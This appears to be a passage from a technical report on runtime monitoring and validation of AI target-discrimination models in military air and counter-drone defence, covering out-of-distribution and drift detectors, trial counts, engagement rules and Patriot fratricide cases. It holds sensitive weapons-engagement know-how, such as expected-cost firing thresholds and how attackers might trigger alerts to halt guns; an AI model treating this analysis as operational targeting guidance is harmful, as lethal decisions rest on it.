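| F-16, Strait of Hormuz, December 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Another US aircraft targeted it after drone and missile attacks |

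## Detecting in service that a model is outside its validated conditions

Monitoring software that runs alongside a target-discrimination model can sometimes warn a crew, before anyone fires, that the model is outside its validated conditions. It can look for a single object unlike the training examples, called an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, or for drift, which is a change in the whole stream of data.

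A monitor built for one of these tasks may fail at the other. DataEval points out that a few unusual objects can go unnoticed in a batch that looks normal overall. Conversely, if an aging radar receiver makes every echo slightly weaker, the change is noticeable in the average of a thousand tracks but not in any single track.

### Scoring a single object

Most OOD detectors give each object a score and flag it if the score crosses a threshold. Engineers can set the threshold using only familiar objects, for instance so that the detector flags 5% of them. This fixes the false-alarm rate but does not determine how many unfamiliar objects the detector will catch.

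The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the model's confidence in its top label:

$$s(x) = \max_k p_k$$

A low value counts as a warning, but the earlier quadcopter that a model labelled a bird with 98% confidence would pass this check.

The energy score uses the raw class scores $z_k$, before softmax turns them into percentages:

$$E(x) = -\log\left(e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

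High energy suggests an unfamiliar object. Raw scores of 1, 2 and 6 produce the same softmax confidences as scores of −9, −8 and −4, but the energies are about −6 and 4. If familiar birds usually have energies near −6, a threshold of 0 flags the second object and passes the first. The energy score cannot distinguish a quadcopter from a real bird when both get the same raw scores.

Other detectors look one step further back. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called features, from which its last layer computes the class scores. The Mahalanobis score applies the distance formula from the 1997 missile-defence test to these learned features, $f(x)$, and takes the distance to the nearest class:

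$$d(x)^2 = \min_k\,(f(x)-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_k)$$

The averages $\mu_k$ and the spread $\Sigma$ now come from training examples instead of simulated predictions. The formula suits classes that each form a single bell-shaped cloud. Nearest-neighbour distance does not assume this shape. It averages the distances from $f(x)$ to the few closest training examples. Engineers can also update it easily by adding new recordings to the stored examples, without retraining the network.

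A deep ensemble consists of several copies of a network, trained from different random starting values. Let $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ be the entropy of a set of confidences, which is zero when one class has all the confidence and largest when the classes share it equally. For $M$ copies with average output $\bar{p}$,

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \text{disagreement}$$

Suppose one copy of the model is 99% confident in "bird" and another is 99% confident in "missile". Their average is 50–50, with an entropy of 0.69. Each copy's own entropy is only 0.06, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from disagreement, which suggests that the training data did not settle the answer. If both copies had given 50–50, the entropy of the average would again be 0.69 but the disagreement would be zero, which suggests a borderline case between familiar classes. Copies that have all learned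 the same mistake agree with each other, so measuring disagreement does not detect it.

Conformal prediction can turn any of these scores into a controlled false-alarm rate. Engineers set aside $n$ familiar objects that the model did not train on and compute their scores $s_i$, with higher values for stranger objects. A new object then gets the value

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of } s_i \ge s(x)}{n+1}$$

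If nine of 999 stored objects are at least as strange as the new one, $p$ is 0.01. The chance of a value that low is at most 1% if the new object comes from the same population as the stored ones. Engineers can also run the test separately for each class and list the classes that the object fits, which may be none.

This guarantee covers only false alarms. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, a 2022 paper on safety arguments, explains why the detection rate has no equivalent guarantee. Developers have no representative sample of unknown objects, so they can compare detectors on chosen datasets but cannot state what share of future unknown objects any detector will catch.

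### Tests on aerial targets

*An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems Using Deep Ensembles* (2022) applies deep ensembles to images from counter-UAS cameras. It reports accurate classification, low uncertainty on ordinary images collected in the field, and high uncertainty on OOD images. However, the researchers created the OOD images by altering ordinary ones. The result supports using ensembles to detect degraded images, but it does not show whether they would detect a new type of drone.

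In an experiment more relevant to air defence, Loukovitis, Arsenos and colleagues (2025) trained a camera-based detector on aeroplanes and helicopters, then showed it drones. *Model-Agnostic Open-Set Air-to-Air Visual Object Detection for Reliable UAV Perception* describes the work, which used footage from aircraft in flight. The task is open-set recognition, in which the software may also label an object "unknown". Their method accepts an object as known only if it passes two checks, one on softmax confidence and one on how clearly its features belong to a single known class.

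On the benchmark footage, the combined method reached an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.916 for softmax confidence alone and 0.870 for the energy score. At a threshold that let 5% of unknown objects through, it kept 92.7% of the known ones. It slowed the detector only from 24.07 to 23.96 images per second.

After training on artificially degraded images, the combined method had an AUROC of 0.874 on separate real flights, which means it rated an unknown object as more familiar than a known one in about one comparison in eight. Softmax entropy, whose best version had scored 0.939 on the benchmark, fell to 0.798 on the flights. A buyer who relied on the benchmark alone would have overestimated both methods, especially entropy.

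These figures also cover only the drones that the detector found. If a network trained on crewed aircraft does not detect a distant drone, it produces no score to flag. The researchers also discarded detections with confidence below 0.2, because many were duplicates or failed predictions. Without that step, the best AUROC on the benchmark was 0.85 and all the others were below 0.76. The same filter could remove a faint drone from a crew's display.

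In a follow-up, *Fast Post-Hoc Confidence Fusion for 3-Class Open-Set Aerial Object Detection* (2025), Loukovitis, Karampinis and Voulodimos trained a small network to combine several scores and sort detections into known objects, unknown objects and background. Without a background class, a patch of cloud and an unfamiliar drone may both get an "unknown" label, although only the drone needs attention. The network trains in under two minutes on an ordinary processor, so a unit could retrain it in the field.

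It needs examples of unknown objects, however, and the choice of examples had a large effect:

| Unknown examples used in training | AUROC on real flights, known against unknown |
|---|---|
| Drones from the same flight data | 0.897 |
| Everyday objects from a general photo collection | 0.867 |
| Artificial features outside the known classes | 0.835 |
| Drones from an unrelated dataset | 0.823 |

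Only the first version beat the 0.874 of the earlier method, which fitted its scores without unknown examples. Using unrelated drones gave a worse result than using photographs of everyday objects. Tuning a monitor on last year's drones may therefore not improve its performance against this year's, and may even reduce it.

### Near and far unknowns

Unfamiliar objects differ in how closely they resemble a model's training data. For a model trained on missiles and birds, random noise is very unlike that data, while a small drone with a bird's speed and echo strength is close to it. The vehicle experiments showed that tests on inputs as unfamiliar as noise can be misleading, because one radar classifier rejected noise almost perfectly but rejected unfamiliar military vehicles much less reliably.

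*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) measures this difference with unknown images from the validation set of the ImageNet photograph collection, so they closely resemble the known ones. The usual measure is the share of unknown images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known ones. Across 21 detectors and all the networks tested, the lowest share was 64.4%. With one network, the share averaged 21.2% on other datasets but was 65.0% on this one.

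Detecting unfamiliar inputs may be even harder for drones on radar. In the simulated micro-Doppler experiment, the software could not reliably tell unknown drone types from known ones. This result gives no reason to expect that methods developed on photographs will work as well on radar.

*MOOD* (2026) provides similar evidence from another field. It tested OOD detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector trained without unknown examples had a median AUROC within 0.01 of guessing (0.5). The strongest averaged 0.531. Materials data has little in common with radar tracks, so this result is only a reason not to assume that detectors will work on a new kind of data.

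A monitor can also become less reliable when developers improve the model it monitors. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 image networks trained in different ways and found that many detectors worked well on networks trained by standard methods but worse on others. A supplier that retrains a drone classifier should therefore retest the monitor, even if the classifier has become more accurate.

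### Do these scores measure the right thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the most direct criticism in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that softmax-based scores measure uncertainty about which known label applies, and that feature-based scores measure whether an object's features are unusual. Neither measures whether the object comes from a different population. In their view, better formulas cannot fix this, because training only on known classes does not lead a network to learn what distinguishes them from everything else.

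In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was tested on dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features almost entirely overlapped, and the Mahalanobis score detected the dogs barely better than chance (AUROC 0.537). A missile-defence model that never learned to use rotor echoes could fail to flag a quadcopter for the same reason.

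Even when the features contain the difference between known and unknown inputs, it may be unclear which features the detector should use. Li and colleagues kept only the most useful combinations of features, which raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they had to look at the unknown images to choose those combinations, and the best choice for one unknown dataset made detection worse on others.

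Even a perfect description of familiar objects is not enough to build the best detector of new ones. Suppose a feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 for familiar objects and 2 for a new drone. A detector that flags values far from 0 in either direction has an AUROC of about 0.86. One that flags only high values reaches 0.92, but engineers can choose it only if they already know that the new drone's values tend to be higher.

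The same paper also criticises the usual remedies:

- **Ensembles.** As the training data grows, the possible models converge, so their disagreement shrinks even though unknown objects still exist. In a related experiment with a single network's last layer, detection got worse as the researchers added familiar data.
- **Training for low confidence on unrelated images.** This improved detection on most of the new-class tests but reduced accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%.
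- **An explicit "other" class.** With cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "other", a network trained on keyboards and porcupines recognised bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice.

Some reported detector failures turned out to be errors in the tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector whose AUROC on scanned documents was 0.326, far worse than guessing. The model had been trained on the supposedly unknown class, so the detector correctly scored it as familiar. After Balachandran removed that class from training, the AUROC rose to 0.911. A drone test could contain the same error if the "new" drone also appeared in the training recordings under another name.

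The correction did not remove the gap that Li and colleagues describe. Across 19 corrected settings, a reader trained with labelled unknown examples reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. The models' responses therefore contained information for identifying unknowns that the detectors could not extract without labelled examples.

Another objection is that crews need to know when the model is wrong, which is not the same as knowing when an object is new. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, show that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety, and propose judging monitors by how well they discard wrong predictions. An alert wastes the operator's time if the classifier correctly labels a new quadcopter "drone", but is needed if it labels a familiar quadcopter "bird". *Unifying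 Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on vision-based aircraft landing, makes the same distinction.

Their proposal is better suited to deciding which labels to trust, but the test still needs to include unknown objects. Someone has to collect wrong predictions on new drones to find out whether the monitor catches them. Until then, the monitor's measured success applies only to errors the developers have already recorded.

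### What the theorems rule out, and what they allow

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no method can learn to detect unknown objects from known examples alone if those objects could be anything. They count a method as learning if, as the number of known examples grows, its error approaches the best possible for every kind of unknown object under consideration.

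One cause is overlap between the classes. In the invented speed example, birds and drones both fly at 20 m/s. Whether a detector should flag an object at that speed depends on how common drones are, which bird recordings don't show.

The problem can persist without any overlap, because a finite set of examples rarely shows exactly where the known objects end. For standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection in this general case is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital radar can produce only a finite number of different readings, but there are too many for this exception to be of much practical use. The paper also gives conditions under which detection is learnable, and images with clearly different content and style can meet them. This is consistent with the better results on far inputs.

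Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that the theory was too pessimistic. They prove that detection is learnable if every unknown object is more than a known distance $\tau$ from every known one. Any object within $\tau$ of a training example must then be known, so a nearest-neighbour detector can accept those objects and flag the rest. It never accepts an unknown object, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill in the known region.

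If the known objects span ten times the gap in each of six independent features, covering the whole region could take a million examples or more. If nobody knows in advance how widely the known objects spread, no fixed number of examples is enough for every case, although the detector still succeeds with enough examples.

The two papers' results agree about near unknowns. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that a lack of overlap is not enough, so a further condition, such as a gap, is necessary. A fast jet drone may satisfy the gap condition for a model trained on birds and piston-engined drones, but a quadcopter with a bird's speed and echo strength does not. Adding a measurement that separates the quadcopter from birds, such as micro-Doppler, can create a gap, which a better detection formula cannot do.

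### Detecting a change in the whole stream

Drift tests compare a batch of recent data with reference data from the validated conditions. The simplest check one feature at a time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares the shares of reference and recent values that fall at or below each possible value, and reports the largest difference. Such tests can miss a change in how features relate to each other. If slow objects used to fly low and fast ones high, and the pattern reverses, the distributions of speed and height may each stay the same.

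Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares all the features together. It uses a measure of similarity, $k(a,b) = e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$, which is 1 for identical objects and approaches 0 for very different ones. With $x$ and $x'$ drawn from the old data and $y$ and $y'$ from the new,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

The terms cancel if the two sets come from the same population, and the result is positive if objects resemble others in their own set more than those in the other set. To test whether the result is larger than chance would produce, the software mixes the two sets, splits them at random many times and recomputes the MMD for each split. If only 1% of the random splits give a value as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation.

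Another method trains a classifier to tell old data from new, as in estimating the Ben-David bound, and measures its AUROC on held-out data. This can detect complicated changes, and the AUROC gives an intuitive measure of their size, but each test requires training several classifiers.

Both methods can raise an alert over something harmless, such as new text printed on every thermal image. DataEval therefore also offers a test for changes in the model's uncertainty. This test does not respond to changes that leave the model's confidence unaffected, but it also misses any drone that the model confidently labels a bird.

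*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compares three open-source toolkits on overhead photographs of land use. Almansour and Tonguz trained ResNet-18, a small image network, on one dataset and tested it on another with the same classes, where its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. The table shows how well and how fast six single-image methods separated images in the first dataset from those in the second.

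| Method | AUROC | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.724 | 0.25 ms |
| Maximum raw score | 0.726 | 0.15 ms |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.773 | 3.71 ms |
| NCI (feature-based) | 0.726 | 0.67 ms |
| ReAct (limits extreme activations) | 0.732 | 0.69 ms |
| ASH (prunes activations) | 0.713 | 0.99 ms |

The most accurate method took about 25 times as long as the fastest, but would still take only 7.4 seconds to score 2,000 images. These times were measured on a data-centre graphics card and exclude the time needed to run the network itself, so a processor on a drone or a gun turret could be much slower.

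Tests on groups of 16, 32 or 64 images generally detected the change more reliably, and larger groups improved detection further. In the ResNet-18 experiment, the Cramér–von Mises test had a consistently high detection rate even with groups of 16. The timings exclude the wait for enough images to arrive. At the hypothetical base where 20 drones pass each week, collecting 16 drone tracks would take more than five days.

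The experiment did not involve aerial targets or new classes. Several features of the photographs changed at once, and the network still labelled 84% of the new images correctly. Even a detector that flagged every new image and no others would therefore have raised most of its alerts on correctly labelled images, which illustrates Guérin and colleagues' objection.

### Watching a stream continuously

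A unit that runs a drift test every day with a 1% false-alarm rate should expect three or four false alerts a year. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that limits the chance of any false alert to 1% over the whole deployment. For each new observation, a network predicts whether that observation or a sample from the reference data is more recent. If nothing has changed, the network has no basis for telling them apart, so it will be right half the time.

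After $n$ guesses, of which $S_n$ were right, the software calculates

$$M_n = \frac{e^{S_n}}{\left(\frac{1+e}{2}\right)^n}$$

Each right guess multiplies $M_n$ by about 1.46 and each wrong one by about 0.54. The software raises an alert when $M_n$ reaches 100. Without drift, the expected value of $M_n$ stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Even a network that always guesses right needs 13 observations to trigger an alert.

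In a flight simulator, the researchers gradually changed the light from day to night while an aircraft used a camera to taxi. Their test raised an alert after an average of 14 runs, close to that minimum. Two older methods took 37 and 161 runs, and the slower one missed the change in 34 of 100 trials. With no change in the light, the new test raised two false alerts in 300 trials.

Luo and colleagues took only one image from each taxi run because images from the same run resemble each other. Successive radar scans of one drone also resemble each other, so a hundred scans of a single quadcopter are not a hundred independent observations. The researchers say their method is meant for gradual changes over many runs, not for a sudden rare event within one.

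A continuous test can also take longer to detect a shift that follows a long quiet period. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) measured this with image corruptions that began after normal periods of different lengths. After the longest period in one setting, a new method detected the change in a median of 51 rounds, while an older one took 245. Air-defence sensors may run for months before a new drone appears, so buyers should ask how quickly a monitor detects shifts that begin after a long quiet period, as well as those that begin early.

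### Why a drift test misses the first attack

Suppose the monitor gives every ordinary track a strangeness score with a standard deviation of 1, and a new drone raises the average by half a standard deviation. A one-sided test with a 1% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detecting the change needs

$$n = \left(\frac{2.326 + 1.282}{0.5}\right)^2 \approx 52.1$$

or 53 independent tracks. The value 2.326 is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds 1% of the time, and 1.282 the point that it exceeds 10% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for larger shifts and adds the chance that a single-object detector with the same false-alarm rate would flag the first new drone.

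| Average shift, in standard deviations | Tracks needed for the drift test | Chance of flagging the first drone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53 | 3% |
| 1 | 14 | 9% |
| 2 | 4 | 37% |
| 4 | 1 | 95% |

For a shift of half a standard deviation, neither a drift test nor a single-object detector is likely to give a warning before the first drone arrives. A drift test can reveal the new type only after many have flown, and a single-object detector can flag the first one only if it looks very different from ordinary traffic.

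The figure of 53 also assumes that every track in the batch comes from the new drone. If new drones make up a tenth of the tracks and each scores two standard deviations higher, the average rises by only 0.2 standard deviations, and the test needs more than 300 tracks, including over 30 from new drones. A large raid could supply that many in one night, but the alert would come when much of the raid was over. Tracks from drones that fly together in the same weather are also correlated, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent tracks.

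Pooling tracks from many bases shortens each base's wait for a warning that the model is outside its validated conditions. The first base to encounter a new type of drone still gets no warning, but the others may.

Lowering the threshold of a single-object detector catches more new drones but creates more work for the crew. If the detector flags 5% of 2,000 ordinary tracks a day, the crew gets 100 false alerts, or one about every 14 minutes around the clock. At three minutes each, checking them takes five hours a day. If one new drone arrives per day and the detector always catches it, only one alert in 101 is useful.

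The best result in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, at the same 5% setting, was detecting only about 36% of the unknown images. Photographs are a poor guide to drone tracks, but a crew could plausibly check every alert and still miss most near unknowns. Flagging 1% instead would reduce the load to 20 alerts a day but detect even fewer near unknowns.

### Checks that do not use the model's scores

A second sensor can reveal an error that the model's own scores do not show. If a radar classifier labels an object a bird while a radio receiver picks up a drone's video link from the same direction, either at least one is wrong or they are observing different objects. The crew can investigate without first knowing which explanation is correct. Unlike a drift test, this check can work on the first drone of a new type.

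It is also useful to track the rate of disagreement over time. Suppose that in validation, a radar and a camera gave different labels to 4% of the objects that both observed. If they later disagree on 20 of 200 objects, when eight would be normal, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The model may be outside its validated conditions, but a misaligned camera or faulty software that matches the wrong tracks would produce the same result.

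Agreement between sensors can be misleading because they may share the same error. Two batteries reported the same false missile before the 2003 Hornet shootdown, and sensors with similar software or training data can also make the same mistake. Sensors that measure different things are less likely to fail together, but some may not detect the drone at all if it sends no radio signal or flies in fog. Published measurements of how often cross-sensor checks catch a new drone type are hard to find, so a force would have to measure this in its own trials.

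Software can check some conditions without statistics by comparing the current site, season, radar mode and software version with those in the validation record. The 2022 safety paper gives the example of a vehicle component approved only for Germany. If half of all uses outside its approved conditions happen abroad, and a position check detects 99% of those, the check catches 49.5% of all such uses. Engineers can estimate the share of uses abroad and the position check's detection rate before deployment, but they can't do the same for the detection rate of an OOD score. These checks find only changes on the defender's side, so they would miss a new drone that attacks the validated site in the validated season while every setting is correct.

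The most direct evidence comes from comparing the model's labels with identities that people confirm later from wreckage, video, flight records or reports by friendly units. Reviewers can then count errors by drone type and sensor. This comparison is slow, and Luo and colleagues warn that a monitor based on results may react only after performance has fallen. It also requires saving the raw sensor data, since the label alone doesn't show what the model received.

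Reviewing only engagements would miss the drones that the model labelled as birds. A unit can reduce this bias by pointing a camera at a random sample of "bird" tracks. If 50 checks find no drones, drones could still make up as much as 5.8% of these tracks at 95% confidence, or about 116 in 2,000. Showing that the share is below 1% takes about 299 checks that find no drones.

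## Limiting use against threats the model was not validated on

If a crew learns that its model is operating outside its validated conditions, switching it off would leave them with far more tracks than they can examine by hand. A force can instead restrict what the model may do, setting some limits before it enters service and applying others while it runs. Each limit adds expense or delay, or raises the chance that an attack gets through.

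### A written statement of validated conditions

The simplest way to limit use is to document the threat classes, sensors, sites, weather and software version that the tests covered. For each class, the document should give the number of trials, errors and training examples. A buyer learns much more from "the model detected 188 of 200 quadcopters and was not tested on fixed-wing drones" than from "the model detected 94% of small drones".

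Official guidance already covers part of this. The US Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing systems that contain AI, requires model cards and data cards. A model card summarises a model's intended use, limits and measured performance, and a data card explains how people collected and labelled a dataset. The manual does not call for results by threat class, so a buyer has to request them. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) requires every model developed for real-world use to come with enough information for others to judge the risk of using or reusing it. It recommends, but does not require, that this information include known errors and weaknesses. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, British guidance for industry also calls for "system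 cards", because a model card contains too little about the equipment around the model.

Janssens and Middeldorp (2026), in *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, use a hypothetical case to show what can go wrong without such disclosure. A civil security authority buys radar software from the start-up with the best test results in both urban and rural settings. The start-up trained and validated its neural network only on fixed-wing drones and did not say so. The software works well against fixed-wing drones, but when attackers send a rotary-wing drone to a large event in a city, the radar fails to detect it and the event is heavily disrupted. Because the case is hypothetical, it does not show how often such failures happen.

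In their other hypothetical case, a military force requires at least 85% accuracy in detecting small drones, and a manufacturer delivers a network that meets the target. When the force asks how the network was developed, the manufacturer cites trade secrets. The training data came only from clear skies and dry ground, and an employee had tampered with it to raise the score. During a hailstorm the radar triggers too early, the defenders fire too soon and cannot reload in time, and the attack destroys the base.

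Janssens and Middeldorp call both cases probability hacking, which means adjusting data or performance measures until a result looks good. The term fits the military case better, since the start-up left out a class. For both cases they propose advance registration, in which a supplier records its study design beforehand and any updates later. A registered design could name the drone types, the weather, the number of flights and the measure of success. The supplier could not drop a bad week of flights without anyone noticing. In the 1997 missile-defence test, a registered plan would have settled which seconds of data counted before the contractors saw them.

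But registration would not stop an employee from altering data. The US manual's independent test dataset, which developers never see and which includes out-of-distribution examples, is a better safeguard against that. Registration also fails if the buyer does not notice that a drone type is missing, and in the civil case a one-line list of drone types would have been enough. Disclosure also carries a risk, because an enemy who obtains the list learns which drones to send. A force can reduce this risk by classifying the list and sharing it only with the units and allies that use the system.

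A model can meet a single overall requirement, such as detecting 85% of test drones, while missing an entire class. If 85 of 100 test drones are fixed-wing, a model that detects all of those but none of the 15 rotary-wing drones still passes. Setting a separate requirement for each class prevents this but takes much more testing.

### How many trials a new class needs

By the earlier calculation, a test that allows no misses needs 59 trials to show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 5% of drones. For other standards, let $m$ be the miss rate that testers want to rule out. A system with that miss rate detects every drone in $n$ independent trials with probability $(1-m)^n$, and testers need enough trials to bring this down to 5% or less:

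$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-m)}$$

For a miss rate of 1%, the formula gives 298.1, or 299 trials.

These numbers apply to each threat class separately. If testers fly 60 drones, 15 each of four types, and the system detects them all, they have shown only that the miss rate for each type is below about 18%. Meeting the 5% standard for all four types takes 236 flights, and the 1% standard takes 1,196. If the testers also want separate results against sky, trees and buildings, the 5% standard takes 708 flights.

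A test that allows no misses also fails many good systems. One that misses only 1% of drones has a 55% chance of getting through 59 trials without a miss. Allowing a miss or two makes the test fairer to good systems but longer:

| Misses allowed | Trials to show a miss rate below 5% | Trials to show a miss rate below 1% | Chance that a system with a 1% miss rate passes the 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
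| 0 | 59 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 87% |

Testers have to choose the number of trials and the number of misses allowed before they start. Suppose they plan 59 trials with no misses allowed, see one miss, and then decide to continue to 93 trials with one miss allowed. A system that misses 5% of drones now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from just under 5% to about 7.5%. Registering the test plan in advance would prevent this.

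The formula assumes independent trials. Ten passes by one quadcopter on one afternoon share the same airframe, weather and background, so they provide much less evidence than ten flights on different days. The trials should also include the crew and the weapon. The US think tank CNAS (2025) notes that technical measures of a system's performance may not correlate directly with its performance in operations.

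False alarms need a separate test. If a model raises no false alarms on 59 birds, testers can conclude only that its false-alarm rate is below 5%. At the hypothetical base, where 2,000 birds cross each week, that could still mean up to 100 false alarms a week. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 birds without a false alarm. The base's radar could record that many in about 11 days, although someone would have to confirm that they were all birds.

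Drone flights take more effort. At ten flights a day, 59 trials take six days and 299 take a month. Russia increased its use of jet-powered drones about tenfold in two months, so even the longer test could finish while the results were still useful. Getting the drones may be harder, because testers need captured examples or close copies.

### Limiting what each label can trigger

Until the model has passed its test on a threat class, a force can run it in advice-only mode for that class. The display shows the model's label, but the label alone cannot aim a weapon or remove a track from view. Class-specific engagement authority extends this by setting separate firing rules for each class. The table shows how a force might set the rules for a missile-defence system that it has started to use against drones.

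| Label | Tested? | What the software may do alone | What the crew need before firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | Yes | Fire, if the commander has enabled automatic fire | Nothing further |
| Crewed aircraft | Yes | Nothing | Friend-or-foe check and approval from headquarters |
| Quadcopter | Yes, at this site | Aim a camera and a gun | Operator's approval |
| Fixed-wing attack drone | No | Aim a camera | Confirmation from a second sensor |
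| Unknown, or any object with an OOD alert | No | Aim a camera and save the raw signal | Commander's decision, by a set deadline |

The US Army once limited its Patriot system in this way. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, whereas in semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with the system, says in *Patriot Wars* that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, which they had built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where objects are more numerous and harder to identify. Early studies that Hawley worked on indicated that the automatic logic was too "brittle" to use against ordinary aircraft, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

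Because of concerns about aircraft, the Army's guidance when it introduced Patriot told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews then used the mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991. Its apparent success against missiles weakened the restriction and left the Army with what Hawley considers unwarranted trust in the mode.

A more basic weakness of class-specific authority is that it depends on a label that may be wrong. Patriot's software labelled a descending Tornado an anti-radiation missile, so the crew applied the rules for missiles. Some limits should therefore depend on measurements that do not rely on the classifier, such as position and height. For example, a force could prohibit automatic fire in the corridors its own aircraft use to return, regardless of the label.

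A model that has not passed a test on small drones should also not be able to hide a track close to the base just by labelling it a bird. Showing these tracks adds clutter to the display, so a force might apply this restriction only within a few kilometres of whatever it is defending.

More rules also give a crew more to remember under pressure. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they kept the launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. When another missile track appeared, an officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The first available launcher fired at once. Hawley says radar interference had caused a false track, and the missile's own seeker then found a US Navy F/A-18. Only the standby setting had been preventing automatic fire, and the officer either did not know or did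 not remember that the software would fire once the launchers were ready. A software lock on automatic fire would not have depended on the officer's memory.

### Second sensors, friend-or-foe checks and OOD alerts

Requiring two sensors to identify a target as a drone reduces false alarms but also misses more real drones. Suppose a radar detects 95% of drones and wrongly flags 1% of birds, while a camera detects 80% of drones and wrongly flags 2% of birds. If their errors are independent, requiring both detections cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.02% but the detection rate to 76%. Requiring only one raises the detection rate to 99% and the false-alarm rate to about 3%. A force can use both rules, alerting the crew when either sensor detects a drone but requiring both detections before launching a missile.

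The calculation is too optimistic if the sensors fail together, for example when fog hides a drone from the camera and hills hide it from the radar. A force should therefore measure the combined rates in its own trials for each drone type.

An IFF (friend-or-foe) check works best as a veto, because a valid reply is a strong reason not to fire, while the strength of silence as evidence of a threat depends on the type of object. Suppose 98% of friendly jets reply and no hostile aircraft do. By Bayes' rule, silence multiplies the odds that a jet is hostile by 50. If only 5% of friendly quadcopters carry a transponder, silence multiplies the odds by just 1.05, which is almost no evidence. A rule that treats silence as suspicious may work for jets but would endanger a force's own small drones. Even for jets, silence can mislead if a transponder is broken, as in the Tornado case.

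A crew also needs to know in advance what to do when monitoring software raises an OOD alert. One useful model is the rule in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) that a weapon must stop or obtain further operator input if it cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. The department's test manual similarly calls for testers to support automated alert or disengage systems and a way to return to earlier versions or safer modes.

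Holding fire is not always the safer choice in air defence. If every out-of-distribution alert stopped the guns, an enemy could try to trigger alerts, perhaps by changing a drone's shape or adding reflective material. It would be better to point a camera at the object, warn people on the ground and give the commander a deadline based on the object's speed and distance. If the deadline passes without an identification, the commander decides from the object's course and from what friendly aircraft are doing. An attacker then can't stop the guns just by triggering an alert, but the crew will sometimes fire at objects they have not identified.

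### What holding fire can cost

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask, so Hawley says the decision in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". No more ballistic missiles came during that campaign, so the restriction's effect on missile defence was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

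The right level of caution depends on how the harm from a wrong shot compares with the harm from an attack that gets through. Let $p$ be the probability that an object is hostile, $W$ the cost of shooting at a harmless object and $L$ the cost of letting a hostile one through. If a shot always hits, firing has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{W}{W+L}$$

The same uncertain track can justify firing in one place but not in another, depending on what else the object could be. If it could be a crewed aircraft, and shooting one down would be 50 times as bad as a drone strike, the crew should fire only if the probability $p$ that it is a drone exceeds 98%. If the only other possibility is a bird, and wasting a burst of gunfire would be a fiftieth as bad as a drone strike, a probability above 2% is enough.

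The crew cannot use the model's confidence as $p$, because the score may be badly calibrated on a new class. They can instead look for a response that makes sense over a wide range of probabilities, such as sending people to shelter. Jamming can also disrupt friendly forces. In a US exercise, a counter-UAS system knocked out a friendly squadron's communications.

Checks also take time. If one operator needs 20 seconds to inspect an object with a camera, they can check seven drones in the two and a half minutes that a 20 m/s drone takes to cover 3 km. In a raid of 30 drones, 23 would go unchecked. A jet drone at 165 m/s covers the same distance in 18 seconds, too short for even one check. Requiring visual confirmation of every target could therefore be practical for a lone quadcopter but not for a large raid or a jet drone. A force can gain time by detecting drones further out or hiring more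 operators, but both are expensive.

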